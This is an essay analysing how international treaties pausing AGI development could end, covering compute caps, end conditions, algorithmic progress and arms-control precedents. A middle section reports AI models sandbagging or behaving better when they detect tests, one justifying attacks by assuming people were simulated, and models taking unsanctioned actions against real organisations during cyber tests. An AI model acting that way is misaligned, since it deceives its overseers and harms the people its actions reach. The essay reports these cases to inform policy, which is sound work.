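*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls on humanity to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and build controllable AI tools instead. The proposal is less restrictive than that slogan suggests. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would cap training at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times higher than the cap in the MIRI paper, and limit how fast an AI runs to 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. When he proposed the training cap, it was higher than the compute used to train any existing system.

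Finke cites the essay's 2023 version as an example of a proposal never to develop certain levels of AI, with no condition for relaxing the ban. The 2025 version has one. An international agency could lower the cap if algorithms improved, or raise it if members thought this "safe and advisable", for example with provable safety guarantees. Systems above the cap would stay illegal until governments agreed internationally to lift the cap. Below it, a national authority could license even a full AGI if its developer guaranteed that the risk was within set limits and that nobody could remove its off switch.

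The word "say" suggests that Aguirre has not settled on a standard, and he doubts that anyone could meet this one soon. He argues that superintelligence of the kind companies are now pursuing would be inherently uncontrollable, and he sees some hope only for systems built by completely different methods. He does set an end condition, but on his own view it might never be met.

The pause Aguirre proposes as a first step could also end for a reason unrelated to safety. The American government would ask companies to stop training above the cap while it negotiated with other countries, and would warn those countries that it might lift the pause if they did not comply. If China refused to join, the pause could end within months, even if safety science had made no progress.

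In the longer term, Aguirre would leave the choice to humanity as a whole. People might decide to build a controllable AGI, or even to let machines run the world if convinced that the machines would do it better and treat people well. He asks for deep scientific understanding and a global discussion first, but does not propose a vote or any other way to find out what humanity has decided.

### The case for leaving the length open

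Nobody knows how hard alignment is, and a mistake with superintelligence might be impossible to undo. Both facts support an open-ended halt. A fixed end date doesn't account for the uncertainty about alignment. If there is a one in four chance that alignment will take more than ten years, a ten-year treaty has a one in four chance of expiring before alignment is solved. An open-ended treaty can also end too early, but only if someone breaks it or decides to end it.

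Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they argue that it might not be enough. They say governments should prepare for a longer pause because they can always shorten it. They also think leaders would want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and concentrated power even if alignment turned out to be easy.

Aguirre also argues that almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits of AGI if the world waits until it can build it safely, whereas rushing may lose everything. This is persuasive for a wait of a few years but weaker for a wait of decades, because about 60 million people die every year, and better medicine from advanced AI might have saved some of them. Aguirre admits that slower cures are "a real cost", but thinks that scientists with good AI tools could achieve most of the same progress.

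People who want a shorter halt often reply that AI could do the alignment research. The AI Futures Project builds its second pause on this idea, and even its full stop, Plan S, would end with a restart. Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to rely on AI for this research. Early AGIs may not be able to solve the hard problems quickly. Stronger ones might, but building them would bring back the danger the halt was meant to prevent. It is also doubtful that anyone could be sure the AIs were trying to help. But if Scher and colleagues are wrong about this, their treaty would forbid the fastest way of meeting its own first condition.

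### Could the halt become permanent?

Finke warns that an agreement with no condition for relaxing it may continue after the risks have gone, and that someone might work to keep it in place even when safe AI had become possible. Inspectors would have careers to protect, and the agreement would shield companies selling existing models from competitors with better ones. A government that expected to lose a new race would rather not start one, and on a two-member Council it could keep the agreement in place by itself.

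The restrictions would also have to cover more than chips for the whole of that time. According to the MIRI paper, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued for ten years, the reduction would be:

3<sup>10</sup> ≈ 59,000 times

A model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train today would then take about 1.7 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Sixteen H100 chips, which by the paper's estimate need two years to train it today, could then do so in about eighteen minutes. A long halt therefore works only if governments also stop people from discovering better algorithms for as long as the halt lasts.

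The book's draft would let the agency interview researchers, monitor their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. But the top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A government could track 5,000 people for a few years without changing the country very much, but tracking people for fifty years would affect students who were not born when the emergency began.

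Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse the central control of chips and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. A private company, perhaps working with government agencies, would probably build the first superintelligence with little public oversight. If the system obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control the world's most powerful technology, and it might never be possible to remove them from power. A halt would give the rest of the world time to set up better institutions. They also argue that the treaty's powers have precedents, since the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control could further limit abuse.

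This is a strong reply to anyone who prefers the race. It is less convincing to someone who accepts the halt and asks how it would end, because the dangers it describes come from superintelligence, and the inspectors would keep their powers even after researchers had learned to control it. Scher and colleagues think leaders may also want to solve other problems before lifting the ban, including the concentration of power. A government that had grown used to controlling its country's chips could sincerely cite that problem as a reason to keep the ban for another decade.

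## Can an end condition be both accurate and checkable?

MIRI's researchers listed conditions for lifting their proposed ban, such as an established consensus on alignment methods, but gave no way to tell whether they had been met. Finke works on that problem, assuming a treaty in which the NATO states and China cap the compute anyone may use to train a model, while a few weaker states stay outside. Members cannot switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. Each time they meet an agreed condition, they raise the cap.

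### Four criteria and seven kinds of condition

Finke judges a condition by four criteria:

- Accuracy: the condition holds only when the danger has really fallen, even though companies with money at stake will try to satisfy it by the cheapest route.
- Verifiability: the wording leaves no doubt about what counts, and all the parties trust the evidence.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a government that changes its mind about AI still has a plausible way out.
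- Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He bases this order on guesses about what governments would want. He assumes they would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and would therefore put up with unfamiliar or intrusive rules. He also assumes they would expect large economic gains from AI and want to lift the cap as soon as it was safe. He puts sovereignty second because a government that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. A government that worried less about AI might care more about checking on its rival than about measuring the danger accurately.

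He then rates seven kinds of condition:

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit, with a vote on renewal | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let one state withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
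| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition that the parties write later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The ratings are Finke's qualitative judgements, and other people could reasonably rate the conditions differently. He rates the precedent for having no condition as medium in the table but low in the text. He also rates the verifiability of an incident-free record as high, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that it may be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused a given incident.

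Finke doesn't add the ratings up, but a rough sum shows how much depends on the ranking. Count low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3. If all four criteria matter equally, the fixed time limit wins with 9 points and preparedness gets 8. If the criteria have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order, the result changes:

- preparedness: (3 × 4) + (2 × 3) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 23
- fixed time limit: (1 × 4) + (2 × 3) + (3 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 19

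A government could therefore accept every rating in the table and still prefer a plain expiry date.

### Why accuracy and verifiability pull apart

If a treaty expires on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2032, all parties can easily check whether it has ended, but the date will arrive whether or not anyone can control a superintelligent system by then. Finke uses "preparedness" to mean safety research together with society's ability to absorb shocks such as cyberattacks and mass unemployment. Preparedness is much closer to what the parties care about, but there is no instrument for measuring it.

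Finke thinks that if companies used the treaty's last years to prepare for a race, the parties might have to tighten the restrictions to cover the preparations, which would make the treaty harder to enforce.

An accurate end condition also requires the parties to agree on what the treaty is for. One government might sign because it fears engineered pandemics and another because it fears that AI will undermine nuclear deterrence. Both can support the same cap. But if researchers found a reliable defence against engineered viruses, the first government would think the treaty had served its purpose, while the second would think its reason for signing remained.

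The creation of a global AI project would be an easy end condition to check, since anyone can see whether the project exists. But Finke points out that the project would reduce the danger only indirectly, by letting one developer spend more on safety without losing a race. The project would then need its own rules for when to slow down and when to go on, so the parties would still have to find a condition that is both accurate and checkable.

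### Finke's recommendation

Finke would impose the cap now and settle the conditions for relaxing it later. The treaty would run for five years, during which the parties would set up an organisation to propose those conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A state could withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice.

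Finke takes the idea of a body that works out the details later from the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, whose parties promised research first and agreed on binding limits afterwards. He puts the limits first because AI advances much faster than ozone depletion. Five years under a cap would also produce evidence about how the restrictions affect safety research. He gives the final say to the parties rather than the new organisation, because some governments will be more worried than others and he wants to avoid conditions that are too lax or too strict. If unanimity seemed hopeless, a smaller group of states could decide.

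The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a state outside the treaty acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The members must be free to respond before it overtakes them. When Finke wrote, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre had taken about four months. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, gives about two years for data centres that draw a gigawatt. If the cap is near the frontier, the members could therefore probably accept a longer notice period.

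With a cap as low as MIRI's 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, four months may be too long. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so a state could reach the cap in a month with this many chips:

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (10<sup>15</sup> × 2.6 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 390

A government could install 390 chips in an existing building within weeks. Finke acknowledges that his figure would have to change if it became easier to build a data centre at the smallest scale the treaty restricts.

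After five years, the new organisation would face the same choice between end conditions that track the danger and ones that people can check. Three of the candidate conditions are concrete enough to try out.

### Expert consensus

Suppose a council has twenty experts, ten from each of the two leading powers, and the treaty raises the cap when fifteen of them vote that the danger has fallen far enough. The vote is easy to check, but it is harder to define exactly what the experts are voting on.

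Finke suggests asking such a council to estimate the chance of a catastrophe like human extinction over the next 25 years or so, with and without the treaty. As printed, his rule would end the treaty if the risk was substantially lower with it. This must be a slip, since the sensible rule is to end the treaty once it no longer makes much difference to the risk.

The answer would depend heavily on who sat on the council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other 62 per cent put the chance lower, so a treaty that ended once most experts put the risk below 10 per cent could have ended on the day it was signed, before anyone had solved the safety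 problems. The vote might have been closer with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the council, since he has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent.

Specialists also disagree about narrower questions that a council would have to settle, such as whether AI that does AI research could set off a runaway acceleration without additional chips. This matters a great deal to a treaty that limits only compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, got a runaway in 49 per cent of his simulations. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, leans towards no, because he suspects that much software progress comes from training ever larger models.

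Even two bodies that study the same event can reach different conclusions. In October 2026 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, both published investigations of misbehaviour by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because training had improved them or because they had detected that they were being tested. A council that had to decide whether alignment methods worked would need to know which explanation was right.

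An interested party would first try to influence who is appointed to the council. A company that wanted the cap raised could hire council members as advisers or pay for their laboratories. A government that wanted the cap kept would need only six loyal members out of twenty to block the vote. Few people who know enough to judge have no stake in the outcome, because a higher cap would bring work to some researchers and take it away from others.

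A more precise question would leave less room for this. Finke imagines a list of technical problems, like the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Solving everything on the list would provide a foundation for safe AI. For example, the list might require AI systems that come with a mathematical proof of what they will not do. Experts could check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. However, many developers think provably safe AI is out of reach, and a proof would cover only harms that someone had defined mathematically.

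Finke would start by surveying American and Chinese experts about which risks matter and which remedies look promising. He expects contradictory answers and no clear majority for now, but thinks opinions will converge as the risks become more apparent.

### A red-team test with no harmful output

Finke's version of this condition would require a system above a stated level of ability that produces no harmful output while a red team attacks it to find its weaknesses.

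His example is an experiment in the 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*. The researchers rewarded testers for extracting harmful answers from a protected AI system on ten test cases. In about 3,000 hours, no tester succeeded on all ten, although testers succeeded on many individual cases. The researchers then opened the system to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten.

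The system would have passed if a treaty had required only that no tester beat every case, yet the public would have broken the system within a week. It would have failed at once if the treaty had required no harmful output at all. Finke's condition is this stricter one, and it is unclear whether any system could meet it.

Even a perfect score would prove less than it seems to. When something never happens in a long series of trials, statisticians estimate the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, by dividing three by the number of trials. For 3,000 hours without a single success, that gives:

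3 ÷ 3,000 = 1 success per 1,000 hours

At that rate, a million hours of public use could produce a thousand successes. The true number would probably be lower, because most users would try less hard than a paid attacker. But a thousand is a lot if the harmful output is a recipe for a pathogen.

Either side could tamper with such a test. A developer could lobby for a short list of test cases and then train its system on attacks that resemble them. A government that wanted the ban to last could find a successful attack, keep it secret for years and use it on the day of the test.

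Red-teaming of this kind mainly checks whether people can misuse a system. To learn whether a system would do harm without being asked to, researchers put it in a tempting situation and watch what it does. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model that detects the test may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or appear safer and more cooperative than it is.

Recent models often detect tests. When AISI examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96 per cent of the runs in one test the model considered whether it was being evaluated, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that alignment is not solved. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties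 that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

A model could suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so the important question is whether the suspicion changes its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. Awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how those choices would have differed without that awareness.

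peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the difference in one case. In an environment built to tempt models into cheating, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took only a couple of days and its author calls it very tentative. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported an effect in the same direction: covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test, and fell when they added it.

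A developer who wanted to pass could make the test easy for the model to recognize as a test, and would hardly need to commit fraud. American and Chinese inspectors would both have this problem, because Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months (Chow 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*).

Tests can still be useful for detecting misalignment. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often justified attacks on people by reasoning, without good grounds, that the people were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes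 the situation as a simulation. On that view a failed test is strong evidence and a passed one is weak evidence, so a treaty could sensibly let a failure block any rise in the cap but should not let a pass trigger one.

### No incidents

People would presumably keep using existing AI under a cap on training, so the parties might treat several years without harm as a reason to relax the cap. Finke considers this weak evidence, though better than none.

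Nobody could meet the condition if it required zero incidents. According to Finke, the AI Risk Repository, a public database, recorded 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A workable clause would need a threshold, such as three years without an AI-related incident that killed more than ten people. It would also need a rule about which causes count. Excluding malicious actors would cut the 2025 total to 159, but it would also exclude misuse, one of the dangers the treaty is meant to reduce.

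A clean record may also mean that nobody has looked hard enough. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had found them with an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts, but the search had missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting records for the outside evaluator METR, they found a fourth incident, which dated from January. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). For about seven months the company could have reported in good faith that the January incident had never happened. A company that wanted the cap raised could search less.

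All four of those incidents happened during tests, and so did the one that AISI and Anthropic investigated in October. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the internet deliberately connected. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The drafters would have to decide whether incidents during tests count, because developers will run fewer and less risky tests if they do, and can call a risky release a test if they don't.

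Finke points out that someone who wanted the cap to stay could also cause an incident on purpose, and investigators might never trace it. His main objection is that a quiet period under restrictions reveals little about what would happen without them. Accident figures from a town with a 30 km/h speed limit, for example, can't show whether driving at 150 km/h would be safe.

### A compute cap loosens by itself

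All three conditions assume that the cap keeps its force until the parties raise it. But a fixed cap limits only the computing that developers actually use. Their effective compute, which is that amount multiplied by the gain in training efficiency since some starting date, keeps growing. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues use, a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would allow this much effective compute after five years:

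10<sup>24</sup> × 3<sup>5</sup> = 10<sup>24</sup> × 243 ≈ 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

Developers who fully complied with the treaty could then train models that would have needed 243 times the legal limit when the treaty was signed, and nobody would have voted for this change.

The threefold rate is probably too low. It comes from a 2024 study that covered only pre-training, in models up to 2023. In December 2025, a month after the treaty paper came out, the treaty paper's lead author, Aaron Scher, published MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which covered models from 2023 to 2025 and included later stages of training. He found that the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score had fallen between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, depending on how he averaged the data. His overall guess for the next year was 20-fold, considerably more than he had previously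 thought.

Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that the 60× estimate might be too high, because companies increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks and because the estimate ignores the extra compute that newer reasoning models use after training. One of these critics still predicted that the compute needed for a particular score would fall about thirteenfold within a year.

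Other recent estimates are lower. Epoch AI's Ho has a best guess of tenfold, though he calls the evidence shoddy and the published estimates he collected run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6-fold if the data and the size of the model stay the same. He also worked on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), whose results imply about 2.2-fold for training runs of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Small differences in the yearly rate become enormous over five years:

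| Estimate | Fall in compute needed, per year | Effective loosening after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 10 times |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.23-fold | 55 times |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty paper | 3-fold | 243 times |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (80 per cent interval: 2 to 50) | 100,000 times |
| Scher's later estimate | 20-fold (80 per cent interval: 2 to 200) | 3.2 million times |

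The last two rows almost certainly exaggerate progress under a treaty. Scher measures how quickly developers learn to reproduce an ability that a larger model already has, which they do partly by training small models on the output of large ones. Suppose the strongest model at signing took 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and the cap is 10<sup>24</sup>. If the compute needed to reproduce an ability fell tenfold a year, legal models would match the strongest model after three years, and there would then be no stronger model to copy. Further progress would depend on new ideas, which the MIRI treaty would also restrict.

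The cap might also slow the drift directly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in a run of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient in a run of 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If much of the progress appears only in larger runs, limiting their size would prevent some of it. But the largest experiments used about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's cap, so applying the result to a treaty requires extrapolating far beyond them.

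The drift could also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. A discovery like that could weaken a cap before the parties had time to meet.

The MIRI draft requires no approval for training runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at signing would fall below that threshold after about four years and two months. At a tenfold rate, it would take two years. Even at the threefold rate, the agency would also have to cut the limit of sixteen uninspected H100 chips to less than one within three years to keep pace.

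This is a problem for Finke's plan, because the parties would spend the first five years without an agreed condition. He accepts that models will keep improving under a fixed cap, but he doesn't recommend lowering it. At the threefold annual rate, five years of improvement would effectively loosen the cap 243-fold. If the parties then agreed to a cautious tenfold rise, the total loosening since signing would be 2,430-fold.

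The treaty could instead include a falling cap, but its drafters would have to choose the rate. A fixed schedule, say a threefold cut every year, is easy to check but could be badly wrong. If the true rate turned out to be tenfold, the cap would still loosen about 410-fold in five years. If it was 1.6-fold, the cap would tighten about 23-fold and stop a lot of harmless work. A panel that measured the rate each year could be more accurate, but its members would have to choose between estimates as far apart as those in the table, and every company near the limit would have a stake in their choice.

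Finke mentions that, instead of using compute as a stand-in for danger, the parties could ban models with particular abilities, such as copying themselves without human help, doing a large share of today's mental work, or carrying out cyberattacks at a given level. He thinks such a ban might not need a condition for relaxing it, because it would be tied directly to the danger. But inspectors would have to test every model for the banned abilities, and a model that recognised the test could hide them.

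## Who can block the end, and what happens without agreement

No end condition proposed so far is both accurate and easy to check, so the parties to an AGI treaty will probably disagree about whether the danger has passed. Depending on the default rule, the arrangement then either lapses unless they renew it or continues unless they agree to stop.

Existing treaties do not show how to avoid the disagreement. Finke surveyed nine of them, on weapons, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer, and found that none set criteria for its own completion. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

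### Two countries and one cap

Suppose countries A and B cap the size of training runs, and after five years they disagree about lifting the cap. A still thinks superintelligence is too dangerous and would pay up to $10 billion a year to keep the cap. B thinks the danger has passed, and the cap costs it $4 billion a year in lost business.

If the cap lapses unless both countries renew it, B can block renewal. In return for its signature, B can ask for anything between the $4 billion a year the cap costs it and the $10 billion a year the cap is worth to A, perhaps as cheap chips or a share of A's profits. If the cap continues unless both countries agree to lift it, A can block the change. B would have to offer A at least $10 billion a year to lift a cap that costs B only $4 billion, so B makes no offer and A keeps the cap without paying B.

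The cap survives under both rules, and the default only determines whether A has to pay for it. Economists associate this result with Ronald Coase, and it holds only if the two sides can bargain easily and trust each other's promises. Rivals in AI probably can't. B might doubt that A would go on paying, and A's parliament might refuse to subsidise a competitor. If the talks fail for such reasons, the default determines whether there is a cap at all. A rule of lapsing would end this cap even though it is worth more to A than it costs B. If B were losing $15 billion a year, a rule of continuing would keep the cap even though it cost B more than it was worth to A.

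The default matters more as membership grows. If a decision needs the consent of twenty states, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agree is:

0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 36 per cent

The chance that the parties reach agreement is the chance that the treaty survives if it would otherwise lapse, or the chance that it ends if it would otherwise continue.

A withdrawal clause can remove much of the difference between a cap that continues by default and one that expires. If B may leave on six months' notice, it can end a continuing cap almost as easily as it could let one expire, since A would be unlikely to want to stay under the cap alone. But to withdraw, B has to act in public, give a reason and wait, whereas a cap with an expiry date ends if B does not agree to renew it.

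### Where the proposals stand

Most of the plans continue by default, often because their drafters wrote no end at all.

- The Multinational AGI Consortium, Christoph's UN organisation, the bans in *A Narrow Path*, Aguirre's cap and the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence would all go on until governments decided otherwise.
- The MIRI treaty, its sister draft and Miotti's 2023 compute cap would also go on, but any state could withdraw on notice.
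- Finke's treaty would lapse after five years, or after seven if the parties extended it. The European AI institute would probably lapse too, if the EU made it a Joint Undertaking with an expiry date.
- Forethought's Intelsat plan has a deadline for a successor but no rule for missing it.
- In Plan A, the ceiling on training would stay where it was unless both governments agreed to raise it. If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the computers built under it, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* mentions kill switches in the rival's hands as one method.
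- An American national project would stop if Congress stopped voting money for it, because Congress has to approve defence and research spending every year. The multiyear contracts that the U.S.-China commission recommended would weaken that check. Senator Sanders's ban on superintelligence would stand until Congress repealed it.

Plan A's rule is unusual because a breakdown would hurt both sides. Neither government could gain much by threatening to leave if both believed the destruction would happen, which Davidson doubts.

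Finke's rule favours any government that wants to leave. A government that wanted to race could reject every proposed relaxation condition for five years, refuse the two-year extension and then be free to do so. His fallback of letting a smaller group of states decide would not help if that group had to include both the United States and China, since either could still withhold agreement until the time limit expired.

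### What happened to five arms-control treaties

| Treaty | If nobody acted | Who could end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | It continued after 1936 | Any one of the five powers, on two years' notice | Japan gave notice in 1934, and it ended in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | A conference had to decide after 25 years | Only the parties together, though one state may leave on three months' notice | The parties extended it indefinitely in 1995 |
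| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | It continued | Either side, on six months' notice | The United States left in 2002 |
| START I, 1991 | It lapsed after 15 years | Either side, by refusing to extend it or on six months' notice | It lapsed in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | It lapsed after 10 years | Either side, by refusing to extend it or on three months' notice | The parties extended it once, and it lapsed in 2026 |

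The Washington treaty capped the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Article XXIII (National Library of New Zealand copy) kept it in force until at least the end of 1936. Any one power could end it for all five by giving two years' notice, without giving a reason.

Finke writes that Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period, which cannot be right. According to ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, a copy of the State Department's print, the five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922 and brought it into force by depositing their ratifications on 17 August 1923. The fixed term ran to the end of 1936, just under 15 years from signature, or 13 years and four months from entry into force. Finke may have meant 14, the length he gives for the minimum term. Japan also gave notice before the term ended, in the last days of 1934, just in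 time to end the treaty on the earliest date that Article XXIII allowed. Time reported that the treaty would "go into limbo" two years later.

The naval powers had tried to avoid an abrupt end. If one power gave notice to end the Washington treaty, all five had to confer within a year. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 expired on the same day as the Washington treaty, and its Article 23 (text also at the National Library of New Zealand) required its parties to meet in 1935 to negotiate a replacement. They met that December. Japan demanded equality with Britain and the United States, did not get it and walked out in January. The United States, Britain and France then signed a weaker treaty that limited the size of ships but not their number. The duty to negotiate a successor brought the governments to a conference but did not make them agree, and Forethought's draft contains only a duty of this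 kind.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for a term of 25 years, partly because states such as Italy and West Germany did not want to renounce nuclear weapons permanently before seeing how the treaty worked. Article X required a conference to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely, for one more fixed period or for a series of fixed periods. The conference could not choose to end the treaty, and the article did not specify what would happen if no option won a majority.

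States without nuclear weapons used the 1995 vote on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty to bargain. They won a stronger review process, a promise of a test-ban treaty by 1996 and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and the conference then extended the treaty indefinitely. Since then they have had no renewal vote to bargain with. The test-ban treaty has never come into force, and the Middle East zone does not exist. The eight smaller founders of Forethought's AGI project would face the same choice, and they would have this kind of leverage only if the interim treaty expired at its deadline.

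The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, had unlimited duration, so it would continue unless one side withdrew under the usual "extraordinary events" clause. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, arguing that the treaty kept the United States from protecting itself against terrorists and hostile states with missiles. Russia objected but could not stop him, and the treaty ended six months later, after almost thirty years. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* says the treaty guided American missile-defence policy for more than two decades, and that binding treaties are the most stable form of arms control because they are comparatively hard to leave.

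New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from February 2011. It would expire after ten years unless both governments agreed to extend it, which they could do for at most five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). They agreed on 3 February 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. That was two weeks after President Biden took office and two days before the treaty would have expired (Finke says a month).

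The extension could not be repeated, so keeping the limits past February 2026 required a new agreement. In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe them informally for another year. President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang 2026). The Trump administration wanted a wider treaty that also covered Russia's tactical (shorter-range) weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to take part until the United States and Russia had made cuts.

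The United States was in roughly the position of country B. It was content to let the limits expire, so it could ask for concessions that would have been harder to ask for if the limits had continued by default. Those demands have not produced a treaty so far. In late September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*), and in November China was still resisting a three-way deal (Outlook India, 2026, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?*). Trump only had to leave an offer unanswered, without naming extraordinary events or giving Russia six months to respond, as Bush had to do.

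The expiry did not immediately start an open race. Russia's foreign minister told parliament in February that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. But either side can change its mind without notice.

In both cases a determined government got out, so the default affected when it left and what it gave up to leave more than whether it left. Five treaties are a small sample, and Finke chose his cases because they resemble a treaty on AI.

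### How much notice

Notice periods have a larger sample. Finke compares his proposed four months with the periods in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010. Four months falls at the 28th percentile, so roughly 60 of the 86 gave longer warning. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and New START, at three months, gave less than most. (Finke lists six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X sets three.)

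Some treaties also forbid parties to leave in the early years. No party to the Paris Agreement on climate change could give notice for the first three years, and leaving then took another year. The ozone convention has the same rule, with four years instead of three. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve months' notice, and a party at war when the notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. No party has left the ozone convention or the weapons ban, while the United States has given notice under the Paris Agreement twice. Strict exit rules probably matter less than whether later governments still want the treaty.

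Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no state outside the treaty could develop frontier AI, and he cites the relative success of the Washington treaty. That treaty is an odd precedent, since any signatory could end it for everyone without giving a reason. It supports a long first period in which nobody may leave, followed by a fairly easy exit.

### A treaty that limits and a body that builds

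These cases are most relevant to plans that only restrict AI, such as Finke's cap and MIRI's ban. Inspectors could count large data centres as they count missiles. When New START expired, each government kept its own weapons, so nothing had to be transferred.

Neither lapsing nor continuing by default suits a body that builds AGI, because it would own models that nobody else had. If it lapsed, the models would probably stay with the host countries, and if it continued, it could train more capable ones under terms that its members had meant to be temporary.

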